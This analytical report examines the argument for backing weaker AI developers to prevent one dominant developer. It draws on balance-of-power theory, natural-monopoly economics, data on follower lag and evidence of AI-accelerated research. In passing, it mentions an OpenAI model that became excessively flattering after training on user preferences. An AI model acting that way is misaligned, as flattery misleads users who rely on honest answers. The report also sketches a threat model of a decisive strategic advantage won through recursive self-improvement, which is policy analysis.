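# Supporting the Weaker AI Developer to Prevent a Single Dominant One: How the Balance-of-Power Argument Works and Where It Fails

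## The argument and the ideas it borrows

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Customers, investors, engineers and governments affect which of them prosper through what they buy, fund, work on and permit. Some people think these choices should favour the developers that are behind, because they believe several rival providers are safer than one whose goodwill everyone else has to trust. They do not claim that the weaker developer has a better product or better people. Their argument comes from the balance of power, a much older idea about states.

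In this report, the leader is the company or state with the most capable AI at a given time. A weaker actor is any developer or state behind the leader that could still limit what the leader does. A leader becomes a dominant party once it is so far ahead that no other actor or group can restrain it. Balancing means supporting or joining weaker actors to restrain the strongest.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as an attempt to balance Google's power in AI. In a May 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly go on to develop AI, and that if so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". At the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, Musk testified that Google in 2015 had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He had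 hoped the new nonprofit would be a counterweight, according to Fortune (2023). His co-founders later applied the same reasoning to him. In a letter in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for that reason they objected to a company structure under which Musk could become the dictator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.)

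### Five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A lead in AI can grow into dominance.
2. Nobody can rely on the mercy of a dominant party.
3. Rivals restrain a leader.
4. Outside support, such as purchases, investment, skilled work or legal protection, can keep rivals in the contest.
5. The safety cost of the extra rivalry is smaller than the danger it removes.

If all five premises hold, an outsider choosing which actor to support should choose the weaker one. The following sections test each premise separately, because any one could be false even if the others are true. For example, a lead might never compound. Rivals might survive without restraining anyone, or they might restrain the leader but also rush it into an accident.

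The premise about mercy can mean that a dominant party will probably behave badly sooner or later, or that being at its mercy is bad however it behaves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI centralization and the One Ring*, wrote that if one organisation controls overwhelmingly powerful AI, everyone else lives at its mercy, and that this may be bad even if it acts kindly, as slavery is bad even under a kind master. He took the comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, which means not living under anyone's unchecked power. A record of good behaviour counts against the first reading of the premise but not the second.

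### Balance-of-power theory

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power* that the ancient Greeks already practised what his contemporaries thought was a modern idea. When Thebes and Sparta fought for supremacy, Athens backed Thebes as the weaker side, then switched to Sparta as soon as Thebes won at Leuctra. Hume traced this to the same jealousy that led Athenians to banish citizens who had grown too powerful, and he thought it raised enemies against a leading state "however moderate in the exercise of its authority". His model statesman was Hiero, king of Syracuse and an ally of Rome, who sent help to Rome's rival Carthage when it was in trouble because its fall would have left Rome with nobody to oppose it.

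The modern version comes from *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz began from anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. No court can hold the strongest state to its promises, so states that want to survive have to protect themselves, and that pushes them to combine against whoever threatens to overpower them. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, Walt (1985) described the choice in terms that apply almost unchanged to AI. To ally with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies. A newcomer also has more influence on the more vulnerable side, because that side needs more help.

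Stephen Walt also amended the theory, arguing in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats and not against power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its overall strength, how near it is, how well it can attack, and what others believe it intends. Hume, by contrast, held that a leading state's moderation did not protect it from its neighbours' jealousy. On Walt's account, a leading AI developer with a reputation for care would meet little opposition as it extended its lead. Supporting weaker developers would therefore require people to act as Hume described, against a tendency that Walt found in the historical record.

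Instead of balancing, states can bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest actor for protection or a share of the gains. Hume's example was Masinissa, a North African king who helped Rome against Carthage and was one of several allies "forging their own chains". Walt found bandwagoning much rarer than balancing, but expected it of states that are very weak or have no allies available. This suggests that people are most tempted to join a leader when the lead is already large.

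Buck-passing means leaving others to do the balancing. In 1936, when German troops marched into the Rhineland, a region of Germany that treaties had closed to them, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Hitler. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, compare this example of Waltz's with the opposite mistake, chain-ganging, in which states tie themselves to a reckless ally because its defeat would endanger them, as happened in 1914. They argue that leaders in 1914 wrongly believed attack had the advantage, so an ally might fall quickly, whereas leaders in the 1930s wrongly believed defence had the advantage and thought they could wait. Similarly, people who expect an AI developer's lead to become decisive within months may back any rival, however careless, and people who expect that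 to take decades may leave the balancing to someone else.

The theory gives only limited support to the case for helping weaker AI developers. It is mainly an account of what states tend to do, while the argument about AI is advice. Hume pointed out that no general coalition ever formed against Rome, and complained that Britain, balancing against France, had run up ruinous debts by fighting on for years after it could have had the same peace terms. The theory also doesn't favour having as many rivals as possible. International relations scholars call each great power a pole, so a world with one is unipolar, with two bipolar and with several multipolar. Waltz thought two poles more stable than many, because with only two, neither power can leave it to others to resist its rival, and neither needs an ally enough to follow it into a reckless war.

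The other difficulty is that the theory assumes anarchy. That describes states fairly well, and Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, still used the theory to explain how other countries were reacting to Donald Trump's threats. But companies operate under governments that can enforce a contract or break up a firm. The theory therefore applies fully to companies only when the law can't constrain them, either because a developer has grown too powerful for its government to control or because the two have become allies.

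### Three kinds of monopoly

People who warn of an AI monopoly may mean any of three things, and the case for supporting weaker actors differs for each.

The mildest is a large market share, where one company sells most of the AI that people buy and may raise prices, impose bad terms or drop customers it dislikes. Such a company is still a long way from dominance. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Customers who can leave the company or sue it are not at its mercy. The argument then becomes the ordinary case for competition, and buying from the second-placed firm is a sensible response.

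Control of an input that others need, such as chips, data centres or access to the best models, is harder to see. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) objected that a handful of private companies were coming to decide who can work at the frontier. Counting sellers is misleading here. Cotton-Barratt imagined a single project that trains the world's most powerful models and licenses them to many companies, which adapt and resell them. Customers would see many sellers, but one project would control the models they all depend on. A small developer that rents its model from the leader restrains the leader very little, however many customers it wins, so support would do more good if it went to another source of the input.

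The most serious kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how its believers expect it to come about. AI systems would take over most of the research that improves AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Progress would then depend on the quality of a developer's existing systems, so the leader would keep pulling further ahead, and even a small head start would become impossible to close. The leader would use its systems to develop weapons, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, and defences that make nuclear deterrence ineffective. It could then easily neutralise its opponents and shut down every other AI programme. The result would be what the philosopher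 Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, an order in which a single decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

Once a single AI developer dominates, there is no court to appeal to and no second-placed firm to buy from, so support for weaker actors can only work before then. Hume took some comfort in the idea that enormous empires ruin themselves because they have to entrust distant frontiers to hired soldiers who feel no loyalty. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports a related observation by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that organisations are hampered by their own growth. A dominant party whose AI did the work of soldiers and officials might escape that check.

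Market dominance and a decisive strategic advantage are different kinds of monopoly, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. A company with most of the sales may lose them to a better model next year, while a laboratory that sold nothing could in principle reach a decisive strategic advantage by keeping its best systems for its own research. An argument that uses market-share figures to predict world domination therefore has to explain how one would lead to the other.

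Writers on AI have borrowed the terms unipolar, for a future with one dominant party, and multipolar, for one in which several actors hold comparable power. They disagree about which is likelier. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, leans towards the multipolar outcome, partly because he doubts that self-improvement will be fast enough for a leader to outpace close rivals, and partly because he expects coalitions to form against anyone seeking dominance. Amadori and colleagues also describe people who expect AI to replace much human labour without overturning the balance of military power. These people think only the two milder monopolies are worth worrying about. Others expect humans to lose control of superintelligent AI whoever builds it. If they are right, keeping more developers in the race offers no protection.

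Even people who expect a decisive strategic advantage seldom conclude that everyone should back the runner-up. Many conclude that their own side must win, usually a coalition of democracies led by the United States. They accept that a lead can become dominance, but they exempt their own side from the rule that nobody can be relied on to show mercy.

### Who is weaker in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind and release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The governments of the United States and China are also involved as customers, regulators and possible holders of a decisive advantage.

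Which of these is weaker depends on the measure. In spring 2026 an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. At about the same time, Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* mentioned an assessment that Anthropic had overtaken it. By that measure, a buyer who chose Anthropic to support the smaller company might have been supporting the larger one. Rankings by users, computing power or the quality of the best model may also differ. A Chinese open-weight developer may be weaker than OpenAI on most counts but have a powerful state behind it, so an American firm that adopts its model to restrain OpenAI is also taking a side between countries. A government that has no advanced model of its own can still close a data centre.

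Balancing depends on which developers could restrain which others, and this changes over time. OpenAI was the weaker side in 2015. By April 2026, Altman was calling it "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago" in *Our principles*. He also warned against a future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence, and proposed putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible. That would spread the use of AI but would not by itself spread control over the models, although Altman added that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. Anyone who supported OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google would now have to ask, as the Athenians did after Leuctra, whether to change sides.

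### The case for one careful developer

The opposing view is that one careful developer is safer than several hurried ones. If a single mistake with a very capable system could do irreparable harm, each additional developer at the frontier makes that mistake more likely. A company with a rival close behind will also hesitate to hold back a finished model for six months of tests, while a careful developer far ahead can take that time. On this view, outsiders who care about safety should find the most careful developer near the front and help it extend its lead.

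OpenAI once accepted this reasoning against its own competitive interest. In its Charter (2018), the company worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then be siding with the leader to end a race, rather than for protection or a share of the gains. Euronews (2026) noted that the company's new principles do not mention stepping aside. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one with power broadly distributed. They also wanted an international organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary, which could ease the race without letting one company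 win it.

People who favour balancing accept much of the case against it. Konwinski takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and says the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. Cotton-Barratt concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to keep safety standards high. The two sides disagree largely about what outsiders can know. Backing one careful developer works only if outsiders pick the right one and it stays careful once it no longer needs anyone's approval. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. Backing the weaker developer requires less confidence in anyone's character, but it depends on rivals restraining the leader more than they hurry it.

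## Whether a lead in AI grows into lasting dominance

The case for supporting weaker developers starts from the premise that a lead in AI can grow into dominance. Google's history counts against this premise. In 2017 its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and the company had ample money and industrial-scale computing. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this made Google the obvious candidate for AI monopolist, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Anyone who expects a lead to last this time has to explain what has changed. The usual answers are that training has become too expensive for newcomers and that AI has started to do the research that produces better AI.

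### What widens a lead

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin describes a general worry about scale, that an actor with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress. The ratio between them grows only if the larger actor makes more than twice the progress. Suppose a follower has 100 units of resources and adds 10 in a year. If a leader with 200 units adds 20, both grow by a tenth and the leader is still exactly twice as big. If the leader adds 24, the ratio rises to 2.04, and the leader begins the next year with a slightly larger advantage.

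Economists have a narrower version of this idea, the natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Formally, the cost function must be subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, then C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). High fixed costs and low marginal costs tend to make costs subadditive. A railway has to lay its track before it carries any passengers, and a second railway on the same route repeats that expense. AI looks similar, since training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the average computing cost of a query would therefore keep falling as use grew, which favours the firm with the most users.

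Narechania also thought data would reinforce the effect. The first company to market collects data from its customers before any competitor can, uses it to improve the product, and so attracts more customers. In a later article, Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman called for the government to act, for instance by regulating prices or building a public competitor, before a monopolist consolidated its position. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), also worried that economies of scale could tip the market towards a few firms.

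Some customers will pay very high prices for the best model, and that revenue helps the leader stay ahead. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a blog post from April 2026, gives the example of cybersecurity. If attackers use a very powerful model, defenders need one at least as good, so neither side can save money by using last year's model. The same may become true of litigation, financial trading and fraud prevention.

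Computing power can also widen a lead by letting the leader gain more from the same research idea. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses ideas that help large training runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a change to a model's design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Davidson asks whether software improvements could speed up further improvements without more chips, and he thinks such ideas slow this process only slightly. But they also affect the gap between developers, because a follower with far fewer chips can perfectly copy an idea of this kind that the leader publishes and still gain less from it.

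Recursive self-improvement would tie all these advantages together, because the chips that train a developer's models would also run its automated researchers.

### Why followers might keep up

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reject the natural-monopoly account, pointing first to the current market. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all had a plausible claim to the world's best model. Prices also fell as quality rose. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. A monopolist would have had little reason to cut its price so far.

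They then compare the fixed cost with the size of the market. They cite estimates of about $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT for its users, and more than $13 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those numbers, a single firm serving all the customers would spend $6 billion, while two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion. Costs are still technically subadditive, but a second firm raises the total by only about a sixth, and revenue is enough to cover it.

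This step is weaker than it looks, because one training run is only part of the cost of staying at the front. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that frontier companies are spending all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, on research and development. If a rival must match that spending to keep up, the fixed cost is many times larger than their comparison implies.

Their main argument is about fast-following, which means matching the leader's earlier results some months later at much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect more of this:

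- Better methods keep making training cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months.
- Ability rises as a power law of the computing used in training, so doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. A follower that spends far less than the leader therefore ends up only somewhat behind.

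Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months, the first railway would not have kept its monopoly for long. Critics of the DeepSeek comparison object that the $5 million figure leaves out the research that came before the training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out the same kind of cost, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method without redoing the research.

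The argument about user data has weakened the most. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires good problems and good virtual environments for the model to practise in, and Goldstein and Salib call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". They add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became excessively flattering. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take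 55% by late 2026.

That removes one advantage of being first but may create another. A follower no longer needs a billion users, but it does need suppliers of practice environments and the money to build or buy them. Qian notes that China's industry for this kind of training data is at a very early stage compared with America's.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may be useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent. In AI, a frontier company could earn high profits for a few months before fast followers competed them away, and it would then have to innovate again. They say that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best policy might be to do nothing for now.

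Goldstein and Salib also say that Narechania, Sitaraman, Korinek and Vipra all wrote before DeepSeek's release and the turn to reinforcement learning. That is a good reply to the argument from user data, but a weaker one to worries about the rest of the industry. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so they don't address what happens when one company owns several layers of the industry. They concede that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Both sides could therefore be right, because model developers could compete vigorously while all depending on a few suppliers.

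A more basic limit is that fast-following lowers the cost only of abilities the leader already has. A company that wants to automate its customer service loses little by using a model six months behind the best, while a bank facing attackers with the newest model could lose a great deal. Whether the lead gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the leader can do during those six months.

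### An illustrative model

A toy model helps to separate the two forces. Let R be the leader's research capacity divided by the follower's, so that R = 1 is a tie. Let k stand for how strongly a lead compounds and d for how fast know-how diffuses from the leader to the follower, both per year. Then suppose that

growth rate of ln R = (k − d)(R − 1).

The left side is the ratio's proportional rate of change. On the right, R − 1 is the size of the lead. A bigger lead gives the leader more to build on and the follower more to copy. The equation is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured k or d.

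The gap keeps widening when k is greater than d and closes when d is greater than k. The follower's shortfall, 1 − 1/R, is the fraction of the leader's capacity that the follower lacks, and it changes by a factor of e^(k−d) each year. For example, if a follower has 80% of the leader's capacity, R is 1.25 and the shortfall is 20%.

| Years from now | R if k exceeds d by 0.4 | R if k equals d | R if d exceeds k by 0.4 |
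|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 106 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

In the runaway case, R becomes infinite just after the fourth year. The infinite value is an artefact of the equation, since real developers run into limits, but the timing still matters. For the first two years the leader has less than twice the follower's capacity, and almost all the divergence comes at the end. Anyone who waited for clear proof of a runaway would have little time left to respond.

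In the model, a one-off gift that halves the follower's initial shortfall, from 20% to 10%, delays the runaway by about 1.7 years but doesn't prevent it. Preventing it requires changing k or d, and Buterin's proposals for spreading technology are meant to change d.

The model can't reproduce what happened to Google, because its equation lets a follower catch up with the leader but never overtake it. In reality, a follower sometimes has a better idea, and a new company can enter the contest. The model therefore overstates how secure a leader is, at least while most new ideas come from people rather than from the leader's own AI systems.

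### How far behind the followers are

The easiest way to see the effect of k and d is to measure how long followers take to match the leader. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and looked for the first day a public proprietary model had reached it. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts (reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Epoch AI measured hacking and related skills, as Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, estimates where the Chinese developers may be heading.

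| Follower | What the measure covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, from China | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models as a group | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.3, from China | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
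| Chinese models | Possible future lag | Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. This fits Goldstein and Salib's picture of followers who stay a few months behind without catching up or dropping out. Mozilla's figures are more favourable to the followers. It calculated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, and at those rates open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

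The nine-month forecast rests on two changes that would slow diffusion. The United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' speed, which several of them deny, the leaders have had some control over diffusion all along and are now using it.

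People take know-how with them too, and between the United States and China they mostly take it to the United States, the leader. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later, according to a study Qian cites. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as their American counterparts, and a shortage of chips gives their researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

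The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the best models double in capability every year and a follower stays four months behind, the leader is 1.26 times as capable. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every six months, and the follower still trails by four months, the leader becomes 1.59 times as capable, even though the follower has also doubled its rate of progress.

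These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lags are better read as minimums.

Which AI developers appear to be ahead depends on whether one measures usage or revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs software developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But the Linux Foundation found that closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are about a year apart, and OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, but open models' low prices would explain much of the difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue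 above $65 billion in August 2026 and described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", although they thought the newest open models could do much of the same coding work.

Revenue probably matters more for dominance than the number of users, because it pays for the next generation of chips and research. A trailing developer with many users but little income depends on a wealthy parent company, patient investors or a government. Free weights also spread less widely than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, which few of the people who can download the model will own.

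### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, k may be rising, and past lags will be a poor guide to future ones. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff over eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

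Models that only their developer can use bear most directly on whether a lead lasts. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the company's overall progress has sped up by much less than 12 times. But if even part of the difference is real, Anthropic has a research tool that its competitors can't buy. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that when the chart showed only public models, it was still possible to argue that the pace hadn't changed.

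Anthropic also kept the explanation to itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Withholding them may well be good for safety, but it also slowed the spread of the know-how to Anthropic's rivals just as Anthropic found a way to move faster.

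OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, discloses the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

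The slope alone doesn't show that AI caused the change. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of stored-up human research at once. A few more models should be enough to test this explanation, because the line should flatten once the backlog runs out if gw is right, but stay steep or get steeper if automation is taking over.

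Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI hardly progressed by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable over those almost three years.

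Still, the loss figures allow one unusually direct comparison between a leader and a follower. Microsoft tested its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's private test set and measured a loss of 0.819. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI would have needed nearly three years to cover that distance at its 2022 to 2025 pace, but would need only four to five months at its pace since February. The same gap therefore looks much smaller in months when the leader progresses faster. Microsoft is not a typical follower, however, because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same system for dividing text into tokens.

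Google's statements differ on whether AI is speeding up its own AI development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The situation at Google may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did. The October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes new measurements, because it is based on measurements.

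Sceptics also draw on the companies' own data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks, while records of how OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling only much shorter tasks in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, because the company has released less.

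This evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading laboratory, perhaps substantially. It doesn't show that the lead will compound, because followers also use AI in their research. If everyone's work speeds up equally, the lag in months shrinks and the ratio between the developers stays the same. A runaway lead requires the leader to gain more than the followers do, and nobody has done a study like METR's of a developer in fifth or tenth place.

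### Four ways the market could settle

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts possible outcomes by how easily one AI model can replace another and how much capital a developer needs to compete. In the scenario he calls Generic AI, models are cheap and interchangeable, like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are interchangeable but so expensive that only giant companies can produce them. In Specialized Frontiers, capital matters less, and different developers lead in different fields because of their own data and ties to particular industries. In Big AI, each generation needs more computing, private data and capital than the last, and developers not already at the frontier cannot reach it.

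Goldstein and Salib's forecast is closest to Generic AI, at least for models a few months old, and Narechania's is closest to Big AI. Current evidence doesn't show which is right. Open-weight models that trail by three months at a fraction of the price suggest that models are becoming interchangeable, but the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that many customers don't yet treat them that way. Gahntz notes that only Big AI would justify the valuations of the frontier laboratories, so their investors are in effect betting that the lead will last. Even if the investors are wrong, the weaker developers may not benefit. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

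Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four of Gahntz's scenarios. Strong competition wouldn't necessarily make AI developers weak. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four AI companies automate about 6% of the world economy and compete so fiercely that each keeps only 1% of its revenue as profit. They still describe these companies as "immensely powerful".

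## What a dominant party's promise of restraint is worth

To back up their promises of restraint, the leading AI developers have published charters, limited their investors' profits, given nonprofits or trustees power over their boards, and written rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power. If these commitments would still hold after a developer became dominant, there would be much less need to keep its rivals competitive. But even sincere promises can fail, because developers' incentives change as their power grows.

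### Why a growing power has trouble promising restraint

States often fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more, and its neighbour would like to believe it. But nobody can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will gain by demanding more. In Fearon's argument, the promise is worthless even if neither state is aggressive and both understand each other's motives perfectly.

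Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars, and worked out how large a shift in power has to be to break a bargain. If fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are dividing, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, then a bargain between patient opponents breaks down when

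Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that a leading AI developer and everyone else share benefits worth 100 a year. A fight for control, through bans, lawsuits or something worse, would permanently destroy a fifth of that and leave the winner with 80. Today the leader would win 40% of the time, so a fight now would bring it an average of 32 a year and everyone else 48. Both would do better to split the full 100 evenly. But if the leader's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, it can soon expect an average of 64 from a fight. It won't accept less than that, so everyone else will get 36 at most. They can see this coming, and they do better to fight now for an average of 48 than to accept a promise of 50 that will soon fall to 36.

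If the leader's chance rose only to 60%, it could demand no more than 48, the others would keep 52, and peace would still be worthwhile. In this example the bargain fails when the rise exceeds 25 percentage points. The speed of the rise also matters, because the two sides can renegotiate during a slow shift. If a developer's AI suddenly began to improve itself, the shift would be too fast for them to do so.

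Small concessions can be dangerous for the same reason. In 1939 Finland refused to give up tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad, and war followed. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press them for more. Governments face a milder version of this choice when a leading developer promises restraint in return for something that would extend its lead, such as privileged access to electricity or public data.

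Reputation can keep the powerful honest, since a cheat will struggle to find partners later, but it fails when cheating leaves no one able to punish the cheat. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. It makes no difference how many years they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would likewise leave everyone else unable to retaliate.

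A self-interested party, then, keeps a promise only while the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. The invented figures below show how the expected penalty and the gain change as a developer pulls ahead.

| Position of the developer | Gain from breaking the promise | Chance of punishment | Size of punishment | Expected cost | Does the promise hold? |
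|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several close rivals | 20 | 90% | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Clear leader | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | Barely |
| Dominant party | 500 | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |

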